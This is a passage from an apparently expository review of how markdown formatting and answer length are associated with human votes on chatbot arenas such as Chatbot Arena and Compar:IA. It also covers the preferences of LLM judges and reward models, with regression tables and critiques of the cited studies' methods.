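| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The clearest example of a markdown association is o3, which rose from ninth to fifth place when Scale controlled for markdown alone. OpenAI's API did not return consistent markdown for o3 or o4-mini, and Scale showed users the output unchanged. Both models scored higher after the adjustment, although o4-mini's rank stayed the same. When Scale also controlled for length and loading time, o3 returned to ninth place. Scale calls the inconsistent formatting a potential confounder and planned to study it further.

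These results come from Scale, the company that runs the leaderboard. Its policy is not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, so other researchers can't refit the regression. They can do so for part of the Arena's data, because LMArena released 140,000 conversations with their votes. It later published Arena-Rank, the software that computes its leaderboards, with an example of the style-controlled version.

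### What Arena controls now

Style control began as an alternative to the main ranking. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, ranks Grok 3 first overall and shows its style-controlled rank, third, in a second column. The style-controlled ranking has very probably become the default for text since then, although the evidence is indirect. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the web search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, because style has different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if these uncontrolled ratings were already the default elsewhere. It publishes both versions for text, images, search and documents.

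The style features still appear to be length and markdown. The 140,000-conversation release included token and markdown counts for style control. The changelog records no addition of tone or emoji up to October 2026, although Chen and colleagues had said sentiment control would soon reach every category.

Arena added two other terms to its regression in May 2026, after it started turning some one-to-one chats into contests. Voters in those contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings, as it does with style.

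### Why a coefficient is not the effect of adding a header

Loading time best illustrates why these coefficients shouldn't be taken as causal effects. Few people enjoy waiting, yet Scale's users preferred slower answers when the other variables in the regression were held constant. Scale suggests that users might take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression could be missing some other difference between the answers. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that adding a pause would make users prefer an answer.

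Answers with headers may also win votes because of their content rather than the headers. If someone asks which of three laptops to buy, a model might use a header for each laptop when it discusses all three, and none when it recommends one straight away. If voters want the comparison, the answers with headers will win more often, but adding headers to the recommendation wouldn't supply that comparison. Controlling for length doesn't solve this, since an answer of the same length could discuss only one laptop. Controlling for the model's overall strength doesn't solve it either, because the same model can write both answers. LMSYS calls its analysis observational because of unmeasured differences like this one.

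Liu (2026) used the LMArena release to predict which answer won from 11 features, including word count, reading level, headers, bullets and bold text, without using what the answers said. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, the prediction ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu also tried to account for differences in quality by looking at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. For these models, the figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on their win rates.

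Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is stronger than the results support. Selecting models with similar win rates guarantees that those win rates will predict little, and 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained. One of two equally good models may also have given the better answer to a particular prompt. The features used for prediction include reading level and paragraph count as well as markdown.

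A feature's coefficient also depends on what else is in the regression. Bullets had a slightly negative coefficient across all contests in Liu's regression, whereas lists had a positive one in both Arena analyses. Liu counted bullets, numbered lists and paragraphs separately, and bulleted answers often have more paragraphs too, which makes the effects hard to separate. Liu also did not control for each model's strength.

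Even without confounding, the Arena's formula would be a poor guide to whether adding a header helps. Suppose B has no headers. A's first header moves the ratio $d$ from 0 to 1, if equal counts are treated as a difference of 0. Further headers in A leave the ratio at 1, so the formula predicts no further gain. If both answers start with four headers, a fifth for A moves the ratio only from 0 to 1/9. The formula uses one coefficient for all of these cases, and that coefficient also averages over prompts where headers help and prompts where they hurt.

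The effect of changing only an answer's formatting could be larger as well as smaller than the coefficients suggest. Counts are a crude measure of layout, which usually weakens an association. If models also tend to add headers to answers with little content, confounding could hide part of a real benefit. The coefficients are evidence that markdown predicts votes much less well than length does.

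A randomised trial would measure that effect directly. The Arena could strip the markdown from one answer in a random half of contests and compare the results. Because chance would decide which answers kept their formatting, those answers would be no more thorough on average than the stripped ones, provided that the stripping itself did no damage. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to "running prospective randomized trials to assess the effect of length, markdown, and more", and Li and colleagues still describe the trials as a plan in the current copy of their post. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the changelog has recorded every change to the leaderboard's methods since July 2025. It had no entry for such a trial by October 2026. Arena could have run one without changing the leaderboard, but neither page reports any results.

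## Bold, lists, headers and length in the French Compar:IA arena

Compar:IA is a French counterpart to Chatbot Arena. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, opened it to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the kind of regression used for Chatbot Arena to Compar:IA votes, adding measures of language that LMSYS had left out. They started from 137,293 votes that named a winner, all on French-language conversations in the site's July 2026 data release. The paper is a preprint, and it is not independent of the platform, because Simonas Zilinskas is also an author of Compar:IA's own paper. The team published its code and the counts behind the regressions.

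### What the voters saw

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that voting is blind, as on Chatbot Arena, and that users can continue the conversation before they choose. Users don't need an account, and the site doesn't ask for their age, profession or education. Termignon and colleagues think that these users are more interested in AI and digital tools than the general public. They also warn that some voters may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

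Zilinskas and colleagues counted bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji in the answers. They kept one vote per conversation and reconstructed the answers as they stood when the user voted, so that later turns would not add to the counts. The main formatting regression covers 137,113 contests among 116 models.

A second regression, called the joint model, adds length, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. A simple way to measure variety is to divide the number of different words by the total. "The dog chased the cat and the cat ran" has six different words out of nine, or 0.67. Long texts repeat common words more, which lowers this ratio, so the researchers computed it in a moving window of 50 tokens and averaged the results. Answers shorter than 50 tokens have no score, so the joint model uses only the 127,092 contests that have every measurement.

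### Three estimates for bold

The estimate for bold depends heavily on what else the regression includes. When bold is the only style feature, an answer with one standard deviation more bold than its opponent has 27.0% higher odds of winning. The increase falls to 19.0% when the other four formatting features are included, and to 11.0% in the joint model. For two evenly matched models, these are win probabilities of 55.9%, 54.3% and 52.6%.

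The 19.0% estimate comes from the 137,113 contests and the 11.0% estimate from the 127,092. On the smaller set, the formatting regression gives 20.4%, so the change of sample doesn't explain the fall to 11.0%.

Leaving model strengths out of the joint regression raises the estimate for bold from 11.0% to 29.1%, because the models that win often also tend to use more bold. The estimate for lists falls almost to zero in the joint model, and the remaining 1.7% is too small to distinguish from zero.

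Answers with a lot of bold usually have lists too, and both kinds of answer tend to be long. When features occur together this often, a regression has little evidence for separating their effects. The results are therefore weak evidence that French voters like bold text and don't care about lists.

Suppose 1,000 contests are between equally strong models. In 900 of them, the same answer has more bold and more lists, and it wins 540 times. In the other 100, one answer has more bold and its opponent has more lists. Only these 100 contests can show which feature matters more. The table gives the estimated increase in win odds for leading on each feature, depending on how those 100 turn out:

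| Wins for the answer with more bold, out of 100 | Bold alone | Lists alone | Bold, with lists included | Lists, with bold included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +44% | +44% | +22% | +22% |
| 55 | +47% | +41% | +35% | +11% |
| 60 | +50% | +38% | +50% | 0% |

If ten votes out of 1,000 go the other way, the estimate for lists drops from 22% to zero. Chance can easily move the result of 100 contests by five wins, and sometimes by ten. The combined advantage of having more of both stays at 50% in every row because it rests on 900 contests. So when features are correlated, a regression can estimate their combined effect accurately even if its estimate for each feature is far off.

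With 127,092 contests, chance is a much smaller problem than in this example, but correlated features also make the estimates sensitive to other things, such as which contests the analyst includes. Some users pick the two models themselves. When Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the 72% of contests with randomly paired models, the joint model's estimate for bold hardly changed, at 12.4%. The estimates for headers and length changed more, to about 5% each.

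Estimates for bold also differ between sites. With length controlled, the coefficient for bold in the Arena's August 2024 regression corresponds to 1.9% higher odds, much less than the 11.0% on Compar:IA, although the two regressions don't include the same features. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model, and people voted between the models in two rounds. The coefficient for bold was 0.223 in the first round, or about 25% higher odds, and −0.007 in the second. Lists had large coefficients in both rounds, 0.294 and 0.222, but a coefficient close to zero on Compar:IA. The *RSI Arena* regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes, the two intervals for bold overlap, and the agents had retrained their models between the rounds. The drop is therefore weak evidence that voters' tastes changed, but it shows that a single estimate for bold from a small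 arena can't support strong conclusions.

### How stable the French estimates are

On Compar:IA, bold text and varied vocabulary are the features most consistently associated with preference across different regressions. Variety has the larger estimate in the joint model, where each standard deviation is associated with 16.8% higher odds of an answer being preferred. The estimate remains clearly positive when Zilinskas and colleagues exclude common function words, or when they exclude capitalised words as a rough way to remove names. It may still reflect the subject matter, since an answer full of technical terms also scores highly on variety.

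Length matters less when answers are already long. Among answers below the median length, an increase of one standard deviation in length goes with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred, compared with only 6.3% among those above it. The typical answer on the site has 691 tokens, so many contests are between answers that are already long.

The researchers also resampled the votes by calendar week, to allow for changes in the models and the public. The 95% interval for bold in the joint model runs from 8.7% to 13.3%. They couldn't resample by user because the release has no user identifiers. If a few hundred users who like bold text cast many of the votes, this interval would understate the true uncertainty.

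Changes to the site could also have biased the estimate. According to Termignon and colleagues, open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), while proprietary models typically had one. The site later made its policy more consistent. A new system prompt can change a model's formatting and the quality of its answers at the same time. In a regression that gives each model a single strength for the whole period, the estimated effect of formatting may then include some of the improvement in quality.

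### Differences between tasks

A request for code invites different formatting from a request for a translation. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into ten types with French keyword rules and fitted a regression within each type. These are their estimates for the nine types other than "other", as changes in win odds per standard deviation:

| Task | Contests | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
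|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%† | +7.3%† | +14.4%† | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%† | +9.6%† | +3.8% | −6.1%† |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%† | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%† |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%† | +13.3%† | +3.2% | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.9%† | −3.3% | +16.8%† |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%† | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%† | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
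| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%† |
| Maths | 1,472 | +16.3% | +1.5% | +4.7% | +10.3% |

† The 95% interval excludes zero.

These estimates are for formatting features, so the figures for bold are comparable with the 19.0% from the formatting regression, not the 11.0% from the joint model. Bold has a positive estimate for every task except translation, where there is rarely a reason to emphasise words that the original text doesn't. Code blocks have an overall estimate close to zero, but they are associated with more wins in coding and fewer in writing.

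The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Nobody has checked the keyword rules against human labels on this release, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other". Even if formatting had no association with votes, about two of the 45 estimates, counting those for emoji, would have intervals that exclude zero by chance.

Splitting the contests by subject instead of task gives similar results. The estimate for bold is positive in all 14 subjects that had at least 2,500 contests, ranging from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero, so the order of the subjects is uncertain.

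### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

In 88.7% of the contests, the user voted after a single question. The rest had at least two questions before the vote, and formatting was a weaker predictor of the result there:

| Feature | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

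These figures come from a regression without length or language. In the joint model, the figure for bold falls from 15.8% in single-turn conversations to 3.1% in multi-turn ones, and the figure for headers falls from 8.6% to 3.5%. Both differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing several features. Length falls from 10.9% to 7.7% and variety of vocabulary from 16.2% to 13.7%, but neither change is significant.

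Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text may help most when a voter has little else to judge by. However, users chose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups differ in more than the number of turns. Someone whose program won't run may keep asking until one model fixes it, and then vote for that model whatever its formatting. The regression would show a weak association with bold in such conversations because of the kind of problem, not the length of the exchange.

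The size of the gaps in bold between answers may also contribute. The average of the single-turn and multi-turn estimates, weighted by their shares of the contests, would be about 27%, but the formatting regression gave 19.0%. Regressions give more weight to contests in which the answers differ greatly, so the gaps in bold are probably much larger in multi-turn contests, as one would expect of longer texts. If extra bold matters less once the gap is already large, the estimate per standard deviation would be lower in long conversations even if people voted the same way in both kinds of conversation. Capping the most extreme differences raised the overall estimate for bold to 22.3%, which fits this explanation. A trial that randomly added or removed formatting in both kinds of conversation could test it.

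### Which models move

The adjusted ratings correlate closely with the raw ones, at 0.967 when the regression controls for formatting alone and 0.931 under the joint model. The joint adjustment still moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and mistral-large-2512 falls 33, while GPT-5.3 rises 43 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rises 34.

A move of ten places can be a small change, because many models have nearly equal ratings. In the June 2026 ranking on compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, only 11 points separated tenth and twentieth place. On the usual scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests. The 95% interval for the rank of the model in twentieth place ran from about third to 36th. Falls of 30 or 40 places are harder to dismiss as small changes.

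The public leaderboard now applies style control by default. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with and without it on 27 July 2026, using a different set of votes from their own analysis. GPT-5.3 was 47th in the raw ranking and first in the adjusted one, while Mistral Medium 2508 went from second to 28th. A prior belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model makes the adjusted order seem more plausible but is not an independent test of it. Surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fourth in the adjusted ranking, was still well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped from 15th to 27th.

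### Raw and adjusted rankings against benchmarks

As an independent test, the researchers compared their rankings with seven measures of capability that don't use arena votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each measure, they calculated the Spearman correlation across the models that appear in both lists. A value of 1 means the two rank orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship. They resampled the matched models 10,000 times to see how much the change from the raw ranking might vary.

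| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Formatting controlled | Change, with 95% interval | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 |
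| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures. If style control removed a bias that had been hiding which models are more capable, the correlations should rise. The drops don't establish that the adjustment removes quality instead, because every interval includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath only just does. Seven results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be, because they all compare the same two rankings on overlapping sets of models.

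More precise correlations wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose voters have a pure bias towards bold text, and the most capable models use the most bold. The bias then raises capable models in the raw ranking and improves its agreement with the benchmarks. Style control would remove the bias but lower that agreement. Now suppose bold text does help readers, and the weaker models use the most. Style control would then bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks while removing credit for something that helps readers. A benchmark that checks whether a proof or program is correct doesn't measure how clear the layout is, so agreement with it can't show whether the layout was useful.

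Models that format more have higher raw ratings on Compar:IA, with a correlation of 0.60 between average formatting and rating. The correlation is still 0.46 after style control. This could mean that better models format more or that voters reward formatting for its own sake. The ratings can't show which, because they are calculated from those same voters' choices.

The comparison with the Epoch index covers only 38 of the 116 models. It leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which had the largest changes on the public leaderboard, so it can't show whether those changes brought the two models closer to their measured capability.

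By contrast, controlling for formatting raised the correlation with all four LMArena rankings that the researchers tried, by between 0.008 and 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. LMArena's rankings also come from people's preferences, so closer agreement could mean only that the two sites' voters have similar tastes.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. GPT-5.3 is 47th in one and first in the other, so a reader who sees both at least learns that its position depends heavily on how the ranking treats style.

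## Language-model judges and human readers given the same pairs

Giving the same counterfactual pairs to language-model judges and to people makes their preferences directly comparable. Soumik did this with five judges and two human annotators, and four of the judges chose the markdown version much more often than the annotators did. How strongly this gap indicates bias in the judges depends on how the pairs were made and how well two annotators represent human readers.

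### The markdown and prose pairs

Soumik began with 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question once in markdown and once in prose, and the two answers were meant to have the same content. The judges read the question and both answers under a minimal prompt, then returned "A", "B" or "tie" with their reasons. If the content matches, a judge that ignores formatting should call every pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge that picks markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% scores +0.76.

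The paper describes no check that the markdown and prose versions of an answer matched, and the generator didn't always follow instructions. In a separate test of length, it was asked to expand 50 answers without adding facts, and 16 of the results were shorter than the originals. If the markdown versions were longer than the prose, a preference for longer answers could also have raised the markdown scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B preferred longer answers in the length test, with scores of +0.40 and +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, at −0.12, but still had a markdown score of +0.68, so length is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

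The published scores average over both orders of each pair, which may have mattered a great deal. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) quotes a range of 0.76 to 0.92 for the same experiment, presumably from an earlier version of the paper; the current range is 0.10 to 0.76. Soumik calls position bias negligible because no judge's position score exceeded 0.04, but that test used two identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Order had more influence when the answers differed. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions with human votes on the answers, GPT-4o called 4% of pairs ties. Ties rose to 21% when an answer had to win in both orders to count as the winner.

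The table gives the scores on all 50 pairs, then the choices that judges and annotators made on the 30 pairs they shared:

| Evaluator | Score, 50 pairs in both orders | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
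| Annotator A | – | 63% | 37% |
| Annotator B | – | 50% | 50% |

### What 60 human verdicts can show

Soumik and one volunteer picked the answer in each pair that they would prefer to read and use, with the order shuffled separately for each annotator. A second volunteer chose the first answer all 30 times, so Soumik left those verdicts out.

Together, the two annotators chose markdown 34 times out of 60, or 57%. They agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs. These totals mean that both preferred markdown in ten pairs, both preferred prose in six, and they split on the other 14. Two people choosing independently at the same rates would have agreed on about 15.

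If we treat the 60 verdicts as independent, the standard error of the human share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{60}} \approx 0.064$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 69%. Treating them as independent is reasonable as far as the pairs are concerned, because knowing one annotator's choice hardly helps to predict the other's. But the interval describes only what these two people would choose if they judged more pairs of the same kind. With one reader at 63% and another at 50%, a standard interval for readers in general would stretch from 0% to 100%. One of the two also designed the experiment and knew what it was testing.

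The gap between these annotators and the Gemini judges is too large to be chance. For Llama, the result depends on how ties are counted. Soumik compares how often each chose markdown, which gives a 17-point gap that could be chance. But Llama called seven of the 30 pairs ties and chose prose only once, while the annotators recorded no ties. On the score defined above, Llama has +0.70 on these pairs and the annotators +0.13.

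The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. All the judges' percentages on the 30 pairs are multiples of 1/30, so each judge probably gave one verdict per pair, and the original pairs always put the markdown answer first. Judging the pairs only in that order would help explain why Llama scores +0.70 here but only +0.40 on the full set, where it judged both orders. The annotators also saw rendered headers and bullets, while the judges received the raw markdown characters, although Soumik says both saw exactly the same thing.

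### Bias or readability

Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, and concludes that the gap "confirms this is bias, not a real readability advantage". The human check can't support so firm a conclusion, because its interval reaches 69% and the two annotators may themselves have clearly preferred markdown.

A more basic problem is that a win rate combines the size of a preference with how consistently an evaluator applies it. Suppose markdown makes every answer better by a small amount $d$, and each evaluator perceives quality with some noise $s$. In the Bradley–Terry form, the chance of choosing markdown is

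$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/s}}$$

If markdown's advantage is 0.28 times the noise in an evaluator's choices ($d/s$ = 0.28), the evaluator chooses markdown 57% of the time. With the same advantage and a twelfth of the noise, the figure is 97%. People vary in taste and attention, whereas Soumik ran the judges at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. The difference between 97% and 57% could therefore come from a stronger preference, less noise or both.

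The judges' preferences also varied with the subject:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
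| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Each figure comes from only ten questions, but all five judges had their lowest score on creative writing. A judge that rewarded markdown symbols wherever they appeared would not show this pattern. Soumik grants that the judges may be responding to a real readability advantage in technical answers, which is in tension with the paper's main conclusion. Human preferences for each topic would help test this explanation. If people also strongly preferred markdown for mathematics but not for stories, most of the gap would look like a difference in consistency.

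The experiment shows that four judges chose markdown far more regularly than the two human readers did. This difference matters for rankings whatever its cause. If two models write equally good answers and a judge has a slight but perfectly consistent preference for markdown, the model that uses markdown wins every comparison.

Researchers have run few controlled trials in which people choose between formatted and plain versions of the same content. Comparisons of the biases of human and model judges go back at least to *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues. Bharadwaj and colleagues later asked people to compare their edited pairs, but their instructions drew attention to formatting. A trial with a few hundred readers, rendered markdown and checked content would be more informative than all the existing human evidence.

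### Judges that score one text at a time

Many judges grade one text at a time instead of choosing between two, and a small change in how good the text seems may not change the grade.

In a study of whether judges notice changes in substance, Chen and colleagues added or removed list, bold or heading formatting in 20 scientific sentences and asked seven judges how well each sentence kept to its evidence. All three human annotators agreed that none of these edits changed what a sentence claimed. The judges' verdicts changed in 2.9% of cases, or about four out of 140. Rewriting a sentence in a more formal register changed 5.3% of verdicts, and reordering its clauses changed 8.4%.

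The method partly explains the low figure for formatting. The judges gave numerical grades, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts so that each judge would be stable on at least 90% of the harmless edits, including the formatting ones. A grade could also shift slightly without crossing the cut-off. The judges were grading single sentences, which have little to format. The result shows that a judge with a specific criterion can usually grade a sentence the same way with or without bold type, but judges could still strongly prefer markdown when comparing two full answers.

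Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, report what looks like much greater sensitivity to formatting. Their software edits a text and checks whether a judge still gives it the expected score. The formatting edits only add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines, so they don't test markdown. The figures below are averages over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick:

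| Benchmark | Spacing changed, range of three tests | Text paraphrased | Text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays, scored 1 to 6) | 35.0%–52.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful content, yes or no) | 50.0%–61.7% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS (security and public safety risks, yes or no) | 72.5%–82.5% | 57.5% | 83.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting make judges less reliable than changes in wording do. The last column makes this doubtful. On the essays, judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time even when they were given identical text again, so extra blank lines can't explain most of the mismatches. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced reliability more than spacing did. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion best, with spacing results 6 to 18 points below those for unchanged text, but each test used only about ten items per judge.

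### When the formatted answer is wrong

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly judges prefer formatting by setting it against correctness in 500 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. A language model added step headers, labels and typeset equations to each incorrect answer and put each correct answer into plain text. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the edits had preserved the facts. The three judges were more recent than Soumik's, which were run between April and June 2025.

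Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 97.6% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. Formatting therefore lowered their accuracy by at most 2.4, 4.8 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. Some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with formatting, but the study can't show how many because it has no version in which both answers are plain. Invented citations and other signs of authority were much more effective at misleading the judges in a similar test on general-knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time and Gemma 51.0%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable because they used different questions.

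School mathematics is easier for the judges because they can solve the problem themselves and check the result. *RM-Bench*, the test of reward models described earlier, includes questions where the better answer is less obvious. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used it to test judging with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. The better answer was always concise, while the worse one was concise, detailed in plain text or detailed in markdown. Accuracy generally fell when the worse answer was detailed, especially on chat and safety questions. The markdown answers were also longer than the concise ones, so this drop can't be attributed to formatting alone.

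Ballı tested three other judges from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2. Each judge saw the same statement twice, once with a markdown bullet in front of it, and had to say which version was more faithful to a source text. The wording was identical, so no rewriter could have changed the content. But the two versions always appeared in the same order, and a bullet before a single statement does not help organise the text.

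A length limit meant for one-word verdicts accidentally cut off some of the generated answers after a few words. The measured preference for the bullet depended on how long the text was, and in one case it reversed. A judge's preference on short fragments may therefore not carry over to full answers.

### Reasoning, rubrics and order swapping

Developers often try to make a judge fairer by changing its prompt. They usually measure success by how often the judge agrees with human votes, but agreement can rise while the formatting effect stays the same or grows. Soumik measured both agreement and the formatting effect for several prompts. The "reasoning first" prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined method adds a five-part rubric to that prompt, runs it with the two answers in each order and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

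| Judge | Prompt | Formatting score | Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minimal | +0.68 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning first | +0.49 | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | +0.73 | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | +0.76 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning first | +0.60 | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Combined | +0.74 | 65.5% |

The combined method raised Claude's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points but slightly strengthened its preference for markdown. Having Claude reason first raised agreement less but lowered its formatting score by 0.19. Reasoning first lowered Gemini's formatting score by 0.16 and barely changed its agreement. Both judges' scores were still far above the annotators' +0.13. The combined method raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points but lowered its formatting score only from +0.40 to +0.35.

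Agreement between model judges and people is a poor guide to formatting bias, partly because human votes are predictable from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, with no access to the meaning of an answer. The best one picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs.

Order swapping alone changed the formatting scores by no more than 0.06. This is expected, because swapping corrects for a judge's preference for a position but not for a preference for markdown. If a judge chooses markdown in both orders, swapping doesn't change the verdict. If it chooses whichever answer comes first, swapping produces a tie, but the two verdicts had already cancelled out in the score averaged over both orders.

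A rubric directs the judge to criteria such as accuracy and completeness, but Soumik's rubric alone changed agreement with human votes by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Whether a rubric reduces the effect of formatting depends on its criteria, because one such as "clearly organised" can reward headers. *Rubrics on Trial* found that rubrics written with alternative answers at hand were less affected by longer and formatted wrong answers than rubrics written without alternatives. It suggests this is because comparing answers discourages unnecessary criteria about style.

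Telling a judge about the bias is the simplest correction of all, and Yin and colleagues tried it in two ways. One prompt warned the judge about formatting before it chose. The other asked it to criticise its first verdict for signs of formatting bias and then decide again. These are the shares of correct choices on the mathematics pairs:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
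| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning didn't help any of the three judges, whose scores each fell by two to four pairs out of 500. This is surprising, because the formatted answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that always rejected it would have scored 100%. Either the warning had little influence on the judges or most of their remaining mistakes had other causes.

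Self-criticism helped Gemma most, with 22 more correct choices, but the gain could have come from rechecking the mathematics rather than the formatting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.4% when asked to look for "any systematic bias", with no mention of formatting, which is practically the same as its accuracy with the standard prompt. Two more sets of pairs would make the test more informative. Pairs with both answers plain would show how many mistakes the judges make without any formatting, and pairs with the correct answer formatted would show whether a judge had merely learned to mark formatted answers down.

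Soumik recommends either telling judges to disregard formatting or giving all answers the same formatting before they are judged. The results of the warning offer little support for the first option. The second removes the difference in formatting, but it works less well when the user has asked for a particular format. If a user asks for a table, an answer with one should beat an answer without one, but a judge that receives both as plain paragraphs can't tell which one had the table.

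## How reward models learn to score formatting

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data that gives a judge its preference for markdown. Reward models are easier to study because many are trained on public sets of labelled pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced preferences for bold text, lists and other features from such labels to the scores of finished models, all from 2024 or earlier.

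### Formatting in preferred and rejected answers

They began by counting how many of the preferred and rejected answers in four datasets contain bold text or a list:

| Dataset | Pairs | Who chose | Bold, preferred | Bold, rejected | Lists, preferred | Lists, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 700,000 | Mixed | 2.4% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 49,865 | People | 7.6% | 4.5% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
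| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | GPT-4 | 42.8% | 16.8% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 34.5% | 27.9% |

In every dataset, the preferred answers have both features more often. They are also longer, averaging 192 words against 160 in the Arena data.

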